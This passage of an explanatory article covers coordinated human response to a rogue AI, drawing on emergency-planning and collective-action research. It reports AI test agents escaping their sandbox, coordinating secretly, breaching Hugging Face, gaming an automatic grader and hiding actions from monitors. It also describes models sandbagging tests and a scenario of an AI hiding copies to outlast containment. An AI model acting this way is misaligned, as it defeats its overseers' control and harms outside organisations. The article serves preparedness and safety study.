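# Coordinated human response to a rogue AI: lessons from collective-action and emergency-planning research

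## What is a rogue AI, and what would a coordinated response involve?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and against their intentions. In a coordinated response, companies, governments and ordinary people work together to find the system, stop it, remove it and repair the damage. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised the worry that AI could escape human control. Since then, researchers have worked mostly on prevention, by building systems that do what people want and stay under supervision. They have studied much less what people should do once prevention has failed, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that the most directly relevant studies appeared within a single year. Anyone planning a response therefore has to draw on older research into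 managing floods and epidemics, handling computer break-ins, the sociology of disasters, and why groups fail to act together even when all their members would gain.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a situation in which no one any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind today's chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The second condition excludes a chatbot that produces a forbidden answer. It also excludes smaller escapes, which count as incidents, such as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) breaks out of a test environment and its developer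 shuts it down a few days later.

Other definitions are less strict. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, includes any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, considers only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. The same incident can therefore count as a loss of control under one definition but not another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited this as a "significant loss of control". He has a good case under the UN panel's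 standard, but probably not under the earlier, stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control of its systems at a cost well short of extreme.

The choice of definition matters because responders need to know when to start. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. The strict definition cannot supply one, because by the time regaining control has become extremely difficult, it is too late for easier measures. A loose definition would set off an emergency response whenever a chatbot misbehaved. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information, treats it as a matter of degree and describes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 drawn up by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group. Planners can use a scale like that to define escalation triggers,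 which are conditions set in advance for moving a response to a more serious level.

People can also lose control of AI without any system going rogue. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them. For example, programs from many firms might compete for electricity, or for cash in a financial market, faster than any supervisor can follow, and drain the supply. Because none of these programs is working against its owners, cutting the links between them would end the problem, whereas an adversarial system would look for a way around the cut. This is why Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash.

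Only the adversarial case is a rogue AI, but responders may not know in the first hours which case they face. Gruetzemacher notes that deeply embedded systems can interact in ways that resemble hostile action even though no system has a hostile plan. People might also release a dangerous system on purpose, a route that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alongside the others. A slow handover of decisions to machines, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats separately as passive loss of control, gives emergency services no single event to respond to.

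### The phases of an emergency and the steps of a computer incident

Emergency managers commonly split their work into four phases. TechTarget, a trade publication, traces the phases' names to a 1979 guide from the US National Governors Association. *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle*, a page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the usual definitions. Mitigation lowers a risk more permanently, for instance through better building, and can happen at any time. Preparedness means making and testing plans before the event. Response deals with the immediate effects, above all threats to life, and recovery is the long effort to return a community to normal. FEMA's training material also uses five areas (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery) and treats preparedness as a continuous cycle.

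Computer-security teams follow their own sequence: they detect signs of an intrusion, verify that it is a real incident and not a fault or a false alarm, contain it (perhaps by disconnecting a machine), remove whatever the intruder left behind, and restore the service. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), groups these tasks under three headings (detect, respond, recover) and adds three more (govern, identify, protect) for the work done beforehand. It replaces an older model in which a separate team worked through a closed cycle. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams need to share what they learn before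 it ends.

The two schemes fit together roughly like this:

| Emergency management | Computer-incident response | With a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Protect; improve after each incident | Limit what AI systems can reach; guard their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Preparedness | Govern and identify; write plans and practise them | Agree on triggers, contacts and legal authority |
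| Response | Detect, verify, contain, remove | Find the system, confirm what it is, stop it from acting or spreading, delete every copy |
| Recovery | Recover | Restore services and watch for a copy that restarts |

The third row fits worst. Responders don't have to verify a flood, and the water mostly recedes on its own. Containing a rogue AI stops it from acting or spreading further, but the system still exists, and Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment before removal puts everyone back where they started. If containment meant cutting a region's networks, the region would have to stay offline while specialists searched for copies. Gruetzemacher allows that some recovery could begin in the meantime, though it would be slower and more painful. Somebody would also have to decide when the search was over, and the emergency manager's four phases don't provide for that decision.

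### Who would have to act

Suppose that a rogue AI copies itself from its developer's servers to rented machines in another country, and from there to several thousand home computers. The developer knows the system best, has the records of what it did in testing, and can halt everything on its own machines. According to Somani and colleagues, detection today depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking. But a developer cannot see what happens on other people's servers, and it may be slow to notice trouble on its own. Hindustan Times reports that the break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July.

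A cloud company can compare activity across the customers who rent its machines, so it may spot an attack before any of them does, as Nelson and colleagues note. It can also close an account or switch off a server, but its authority to do so depends on its contracts, and it cannot easily tell whether a heavy workload is an escaped AI or a customer's legitimate research. Owners of private clusters of AI chips can switch off their own hardware too, but no cloud company monitors those clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors.

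Network operators can slow the spread of a rogue AI by cutting connections, but a program that has already reached a machine keeps running there. The owners of power stations, hospitals, banks and factories know their own equipment and can disconnect it or run it by hand. But to staff at one hospital, an attack by a rogue AI may look like any other computer failure. Each owner also bears the losses from disconnecting, while everyone shares the benefit, and the harm can be severe. Gruetzemacher warns that an emergency shutdown of power would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

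A national government can order companies to act, pass warnings between them and speak to the public. It depends heavily on what the companies tell it, so Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed regular interviews with developers' employees, auditors inside the companies and a hotline with trained staff. Authority may also be divided. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to halt AI systems, cites a US executive order that splits AI security tasks among five senior officials without naming a lead. Under European Union law, a company that merely relabels a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, so the duty to act can pass to a firm less able to stop the system.

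A government's orders also have no force outside its borders. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that no single kill switch will solve the problem, and that some AI systems can run on computers outside US jurisdiction. In the example above, the second country's government would have to compel the cloud company there to act, or consent to someone else doing so.

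*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) contrasts an AI running in a few data centres, which authorities could find and switch off, with one that has spread widely across personal computers, which would be much harder to stop. Members of the public can unplug their computers, but they cannot tell whether those computers hold part of the AI, and they will act only on a warning they believe. So no one can stop the AI alone, because those who can recognise it seldom have access to the machines it runs on, and those with access may lack the authority to act or a reason to accept the losses involved.

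### How this threat differs from a flood or an epidemic

Most of what researchers know about joint responses comes from threats such as floods, which do not adapt to the response, and viruses, which evolve but cannot plan. A rogue AI may deliberately adapt to what responders do, and Gruetzemacher bases the case for a separate kind of response on this difference. This complicates planning, because emergency managers like to publish their plans so that everyone knows their part, and an AI system with internet access could read them too.

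A rogue AI may also copy itself. Unlike a virus, it can spread without contact between hosts, and a copy can run wherever suitable hardware exists. *The Closing Window* argues that once copies are out, authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied the weights further. The evidence that present systems can copy themselves unaided is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, when it had the opportunity, copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. The report, completed before the July incident, also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

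Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, which is a reason to use measures that work automatically. But an automatic measure can be triggered by mistake, and a mistake does more harm when the measure shuts down more. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns of infrastructure. This dilemma is milder in epidemics, because health officials usually have days to check a test result.

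A rogue AI might also hide. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among thousands of consumer devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing containment, the program reassembles the system. This scenario is speculative and would require a lot of skill, but simpler concealment already occurs in experiments. Some models have scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Responders therefore could not treat apparent inactivity as proof that the danger had passed, the way they can treat a low river gauge reading after a flood.

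The last difference is that a rogue AI may imitate trusted people. Disaster response relies on telephone calls, official warnings and personal contacts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception, persuasion and inferring what people believe among the capabilities that could matter for loss of control. Its examples are modest, such as a game-playing system that excused its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. But a network engineer who receives an order to restore a connection would need to know who really gave it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests stronger identity checks for cloud, financial and online work services, including proof that a customer is human. Responders would need similar checks to verify one another's identity.

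Human hackers also adapt, hide and impersonate, so none of this is wholly new. An AI system needs chips and electricity, and Gruetzemacher argues that to operate at global scale it would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People can in principle switch all of these off, which gives responders an advantage they lack in natural disasters such as epidemics. That advantage shrinks as copies of the AI spread to equipment that the authorities do not control.

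### Is it too early to plan?

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and whether to plan for it now. Some think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Sceptics can also point to weak evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and self-replication and judged loss of control only "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with firmer evidence, but equally against dismissing loss of control, because their assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025 and a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours may be too risky for responsible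 researchers to run. Other experts consider even human extinction plausible, and Wasil and colleagues argue that governments already prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing their exact form or timing. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are reportedly building contingency plans (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). The objection that planning is premature is stronger for some preparations than others. A contact list or a joint exercise needs few resources and would also help against human attackers. Standing authority to shut down a power grid could do great harm on a false alarm, so it seems reasonable to ask for better evidence before granting it.

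## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they took over some servers and copied private data. Hugging Face's staff removed the agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI had seen several warning signs since May, but did not recognise the attackers as its own agents until nine days after the attack began. Both companies later published dated accounts that show who knew what and when.

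| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue | −14 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and repair it | −6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off | 0 to 2 |
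| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. According to its technical report of 26 August, agents began in May to leave notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. One agent, missing a file it needed for its task, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Others replied, and the exchange grew into a message board. Around 26 May, a team inside the company noticed an agent using the board and agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI's account does not mention a response to either observation.

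On 27 June a security tool raised an alert after detecting agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were passing messages and using the software service to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. The people repairing it found an administrator account that no employee had created. Within about a day they took the service offline, revoked its passwords, closed the security hole and reported it to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

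The repair of 5 July was quick and fairly thorough by the ordinary standards of computer security. But OpenAI was launching the intruders itself, whereas security teams normally assume that an intruder is somewhere else and will have to come back. Each new batch of tests produced more agents with the same reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI says that its leaders for incident detection and response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

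Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Such signals are easier to interpret in hindsight because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so staff who trace an alarm to one have an innocent explanation for it. Still, the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet, and people at OpenAI had seen them do both by the end of May. An escalation trigger tied to either behaviour would have given on-call staff a clearer basis for acting than their own sense of what was normal.

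### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

The attack on Hugging Face fell mostly on a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Three days later, Hugging Face disclosed the attack to the public, advised users to replace their access keys, and said it had reported the attack to the police.

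Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff investigating the incident wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code to a model. The commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. They advise other defenders to choose and check such a model before an emergency. A hospital or a water company might struggle to do this, since it would need the hardware and someone who knew how to use the model.

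Hugging Face knew by then that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know which model they ran on. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a downloadable model with no restrictions. The agents turned out to run mainly on an unreleased research model inside a developer's own tests. Attribution is difficult even when investigators know the possible sources, and no outsider had considered this one.

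OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert reported strange activity in OpenAI's research systems. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face passwords that agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the exchange from a conference talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and both companies' investigations had found the same account on an outside service. Each company had part of the evidence, and they put it together only after OpenAI asked for the passwords to be cancelled.

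Luck played a larger role in this than the nine-day figure suggests. The alert of 19 July was set off when OpenAI's agents separately began attacking OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have gone on for weeks treating the break-in as somebody else's problem. If Hugging Face had kept quiet on 16 July, OpenAI would probably still have found the passwords and asked about them, but it would have had no public report to connect them with.

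### Stopping the agents

The July alert sounded at 12:03 UTC on the 19th, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine outside their test environment. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that they used the monitoring tool's keys to keep the tool from detecting their activity, though a system trying to evade its operators would have had the opportunity to do so.

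Once the responders understood the scale of the problem, they acted quickly. In the early hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages. Later that day they blocked the test from running and cut the research environment off from the software service. They also began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch.

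Finding every version of the model took longer. By 23 July staff reported that all work using that family of research models had stopped, and they locked the weights away. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the model at the centre of the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had overlooked this copy for nearly a week, even though it was searching its own computers, had complete legal authority over them and had every reason to be thorough.

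On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage, including the means to forge an administrator's pass, and used it to regain the earlier agents' access. Cleaning up after an intruder matters even more with AI agents, because a later system that took no part in the first attack can find what was left behind and work out what it is for.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and a serious alert pages staff at any hour. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also says it will define severity levels, decide in advance who may order a shutdown, and build tools, already in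 development, that end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI is judging how a system tuned after the breach would have performed on that same breach.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. More than 50 agents joined within hours of the first message. One agent became the coordinator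 and handed out hundreds of assignments to reduce duplicated work. The agents also developed signals to tell one another to wait or stop. The humans, by comparison, took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to notice that they were investigating the same incident.

The two reports differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on tasks that could not be done as set. Both reports trace the trouble largely to such tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The disagreement over motive matters for predicting the next incident. Keeping answer files out of reach would help against agents that want answers, but much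 less against agents that want to manipulate whoever is marking them.

The two accounts also differ about the records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. The two may be describing different records. It would be useful to know which records each means, because responders rely on logs to reconstruct what happened.

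Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call unreliable. OpenAI chose the period under review, which excluded the company's own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes the limited dates. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. The investigators say that they took no payment and that, apart from omissions flagged in the text, no redaction affected their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by concern that being too harsh might make other developers less willing to invite investigators in.

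The independent evidence covers the agents' conduct reasonably well but hardly covers OpenAI's, so the public has only the company's account of the missed warnings and of when each containment step began. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. METR has proposed that outsiders trace misbehaviour back to the training that encouraged it and assess whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

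### The organisations that found out later

After July, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for other cases in which its agents had overstepped, a task it expects to take months. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* adds that the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case OpenAI has identified. Many of the others may be minor. OpenAI says that in some cases models used internet access in unintended ways or lacked restrictions they should have had.

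*OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, by Zahn, reports that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. In one case, agents reportedly accessed an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later. A parliamentary hearing followed 26 days after the notice. These dates are less firmly established than those for Hugging Face, but if they are right, the Australian government waited more than nine times as long as Hugging Face to learn who had been in its systems. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and was already asking questions. An organisation that has noticed nothing has to wait while the developer searches its own records and decides how sure it must be before sending a notice.

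Anthropic, like OpenAI, has disclosed incidents of this kind, and outside testers have been involved in others. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the July attack as separate from incidents involving Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contractor adds a step to notification, since it may notice the problem first and must then tell the developer, who must tell the victim. The claim that Irregular alerted developers in late July, and that disclosure then took weeks, remains unconfirmed.

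Dubach also defends OpenAI for revising its story several times, which critics might see as evasive. One revision added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services. Dubach argues that dated corrections are desirable because they preserve what the company knew at each stage, and that the failure would be to change the claims silently. This seems right, and it also bears on the Australian case, because a developer that waits until its story is complete will warn people late.

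### The pauses in training

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them for weaknesses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, tests and customer products carried on, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

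The second pause came within weeks, in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the repaired environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

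Both pauses are therefore over, but it is harder to judge whether the repairs are good enough. OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when it was safe to resume. It says that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

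### Why the July attack was not a loss of control

The July agents were rogue AI, but they were too easy to stop for the attack to count as a loss of control in the strict sense. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the agents stopped when the company ended the tests. OpenAI describes no case in which an agent copied a model's weights to an outside machine and ran the model there. Hugging Face could lock the agents out with the routine measures of cutting network access and replacing passwords.

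The agents' goal was also narrow: to pass a test. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic grader, and none of the published evidence suggests that they tried to survive the end of their runs. A system with that aim would have had two opportunities that the responders had not closed off in advance, one during the nine days when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done and another on 19 July, when agents held keys to the monitoring tool.

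## What kind of collective-action problem is a rogue AI?

OpenAI could end the July attack alone because its agents ran on its own computers. If copies of the model had been running on machines owned by hundreds of companies, each company would have had to decide whether to shut down part of its business to protect everyone. This would have been a collective-action problem, in which a group gains if its members act together but each has a reason to hold back. Such groups fail for different reasons, several of which apply at once in a response to a rogue AI, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

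### Why large groups fail to act

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not organise to pursue a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. The goal is a public good, which benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped to provide it, so each member would prefer the others to provide it. Many social scientists had previously assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it.

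Olson's argument can be put in symbols. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the cost of providing the good. A member who provides it alone gains

A = F × V − C

which is positive only if F is greater than C/V. Suppose that a search for copies of a rogue AI would cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion in damage. If 1,000 companies share the benefit equally, a company that paid for the search would gain $1 million and spend $10 million, so none of them pays, although the search is worth 100 times its cost. But if one cloud company stood to suffer 5% of the damage, it would save $50 million and would pay for the search out of self-interest.

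Even that company would stop searching too early. It would spend an extra dollar only if that saved it at least a dollar, which means preventing at least $20 of damage to the group. The group would be better off if the search continued until an extra dollar prevented only a dollar of damage, but the smaller companies would have no reason to make up the difference. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the member with the most at stake carries a disproportionate share of the cost. With a rogue AI, that member would probably be a large cloud company or a country with many data centres.

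Olson divides groups into three kinds by whether anyone has a reason to act. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to act even if nobody else does. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice when someone stops contributing, and it may or may not succeed. In a "latent" group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so nobody contributes without a separate reason. The few developers of the most capable AI models probably form an intermediate group. Owners of home computers are a latent group. If disconnecting one computer improves the chance of success by one in a million, an owner who values success at $1 million gains a dollar, less than most people would want for a day offline.

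Olson's solution for latent groups is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed. He points out that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism, so all of them need taxes. In an AI emergency, a government might compensate factories for lost production only if they disconnected on time, or an internet provider might cut off customers who ignored a warning.

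Some of Olson's evidence is thin. He cites a study of a large bank in which committees that took action had 6.5 members on average and those that did not had 14. But the bank's managers may have given decisions to small committees because they were faster. A more serious difficulty is that people free-ride (benefit without contributing) far less than traditional theory predicts, as Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) observe in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Planners should probably expect some voluntary help from the public, but they would be unwise to depend on all of it.

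### Three ways in which efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the outcome also depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies his three cases to the reliability and security of computer systems. Each member chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and receives a value v if the system survives. The member's expected payoff is

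P(E) × v − c × x

where E is the combined effort of the group and P(E) is the probability of success that it produces. The three cases differ only in how E is calculated.

| How efforts combine | Combined effort E | Who determines the outcome | Task in a response to a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Everyone | Hardening infrastructure, for the most part |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | The member who does least | Isolating every copy |
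| Single best effort | The largest effort | The member who does most | Finding a working countermeasure |

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods the same way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples: many countries together can halt the loss of the ozone layer, eradicating polio requires every country to take part, and one country could build a missile system that diverts an asteroid.

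Hardening infrastructure is mostly a total-effort problem. Every hospital or power station that fixes its security holes removes one target, and the benefits add up. In Varian's model, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. This is too extreme here, because the model treats one member's effort as a perfect substitute for another's, and a bank cannot easily repair a hospital's computers. Most owners would probably do something, but less than would be best for the group. Hardening is closer to a weakest-link problem when many organisations depend on one supplier, since an intruder who breaches the supplier may be able to reach all of its customers.

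A countermeasure, such as a reliable way to detect the AI's files, needs to be found only once, so every capable laboratory may leave the search to another. Harrison and Hirshleifer report that, in theory, free-riding should be worst for single-best-effort goods and mildest for weakest-link goods. It still helps for more than one team to try, because nobody knows in advance who will succeed. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%, but it falls towards 20% if they all rely on the same idea. Once someone has a countermeasure, every operator still has to install it, so distributing it is again a weakest-link problem.

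Isolating every copy of the AI is the clearest weakest-link task, since one surviving copy could spread again. Even OpenAI's search of its own computers in July missed a version of the model at first. Varian shows that, when effort is more burdensome for some members than for others, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable as members join, while one that depends on the weakest link becomes less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the necessary effort very burdensome.

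Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest link as the extreme form of a "weaker-link" problem, in which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. Isolating a rogue AI might be a weaker-link problem if the AI needed thousands of chips working together, because responders would then cripple it long before they reached the last copy. Isolation therefore comes closer to a pure weakest-link problem if the AI needs little hardware to be dangerous.

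### Why 99% reliability is not enough

Suppose 100 operators all have to isolate their systems, and each has a 99% chance of succeeding. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So although each operator is almost certain to do its part, the group will probably fail. With 1,000 operators, the chance that all succeed falls to about 4 in 100,000. For 100 operators to have a 90% chance, each would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

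Independence means that one operator's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. In practice, many operators use the same software and follow the same official advice, so a flaw in either could make them fail together. Such correlation raises the chance that every operator succeeds. If all 100 operators always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 0.99 instead of 0.37. But a failure would be much worse, because the AI could reach all 100 systems at once.

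An adversary can lower the group's chance of success. If an AI always broke into exactly one of the 100 operators, with each equally likely to be the victim, every operator would still have a success rate of 99%, but the group would never succeed. In Varian's short model of an attacker, if defending is easier than attacking, relative to what each side stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter it. If attacking is easier, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps up the pressure. A rogue AI that copied itself with almost no effort could be the more persistent kind of attacker, although a defender facing a catastrophe would also have a great deal to gain.

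The 99% figure also treats all operators as alike. If 99 were perfect and one had a 50% chance of success, the group would have a 50% chance, and the 99 could not raise it by spending more on their own systems. They would do better to help the weakest operator. The smallpox campaign needed this kind of help because some countries could not eliminate the disease on their own. In theory, others should have been willing to pay, since the benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the cost. But *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds that raising the money was difficult and that the campaign "very nearly failed". International donors eventually provided $98 million, according to *Smallpox and Global Governance*.

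Finally, the calculation assumes that an operator who succeeds stays safe. Health officials worried about "ping-pong smallpox", in which countries kept reinfecting one another, and a conference in 1960 urged countries to run their vaccination campaigns at the same time. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. A computer operator that cleaned its systems could likewise be reinfected if it reconnected to another operator that had not yet cleaned its own.

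### When members cheat and when they lack confidence

An operator might stay online because it hopes to benefit from everyone else's sacrifice, or because it fears that its own will be wasted. Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt, which is a type of coordination game. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

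Two hypothetical cloud companies would each lose business worth 4 by isolating their systems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company that isolates prevents damage worth 3 to itself and 3 to the other. In the coordination game, isolation prevents damage worth 6 to each company, but only if both isolate.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both isolate | 2 each | 2 each |
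| Only one isolates | −1 for that company, 3 for the other | −4 for that company, 0 for the other |
| Neither isolates | 0 each | 0 each |

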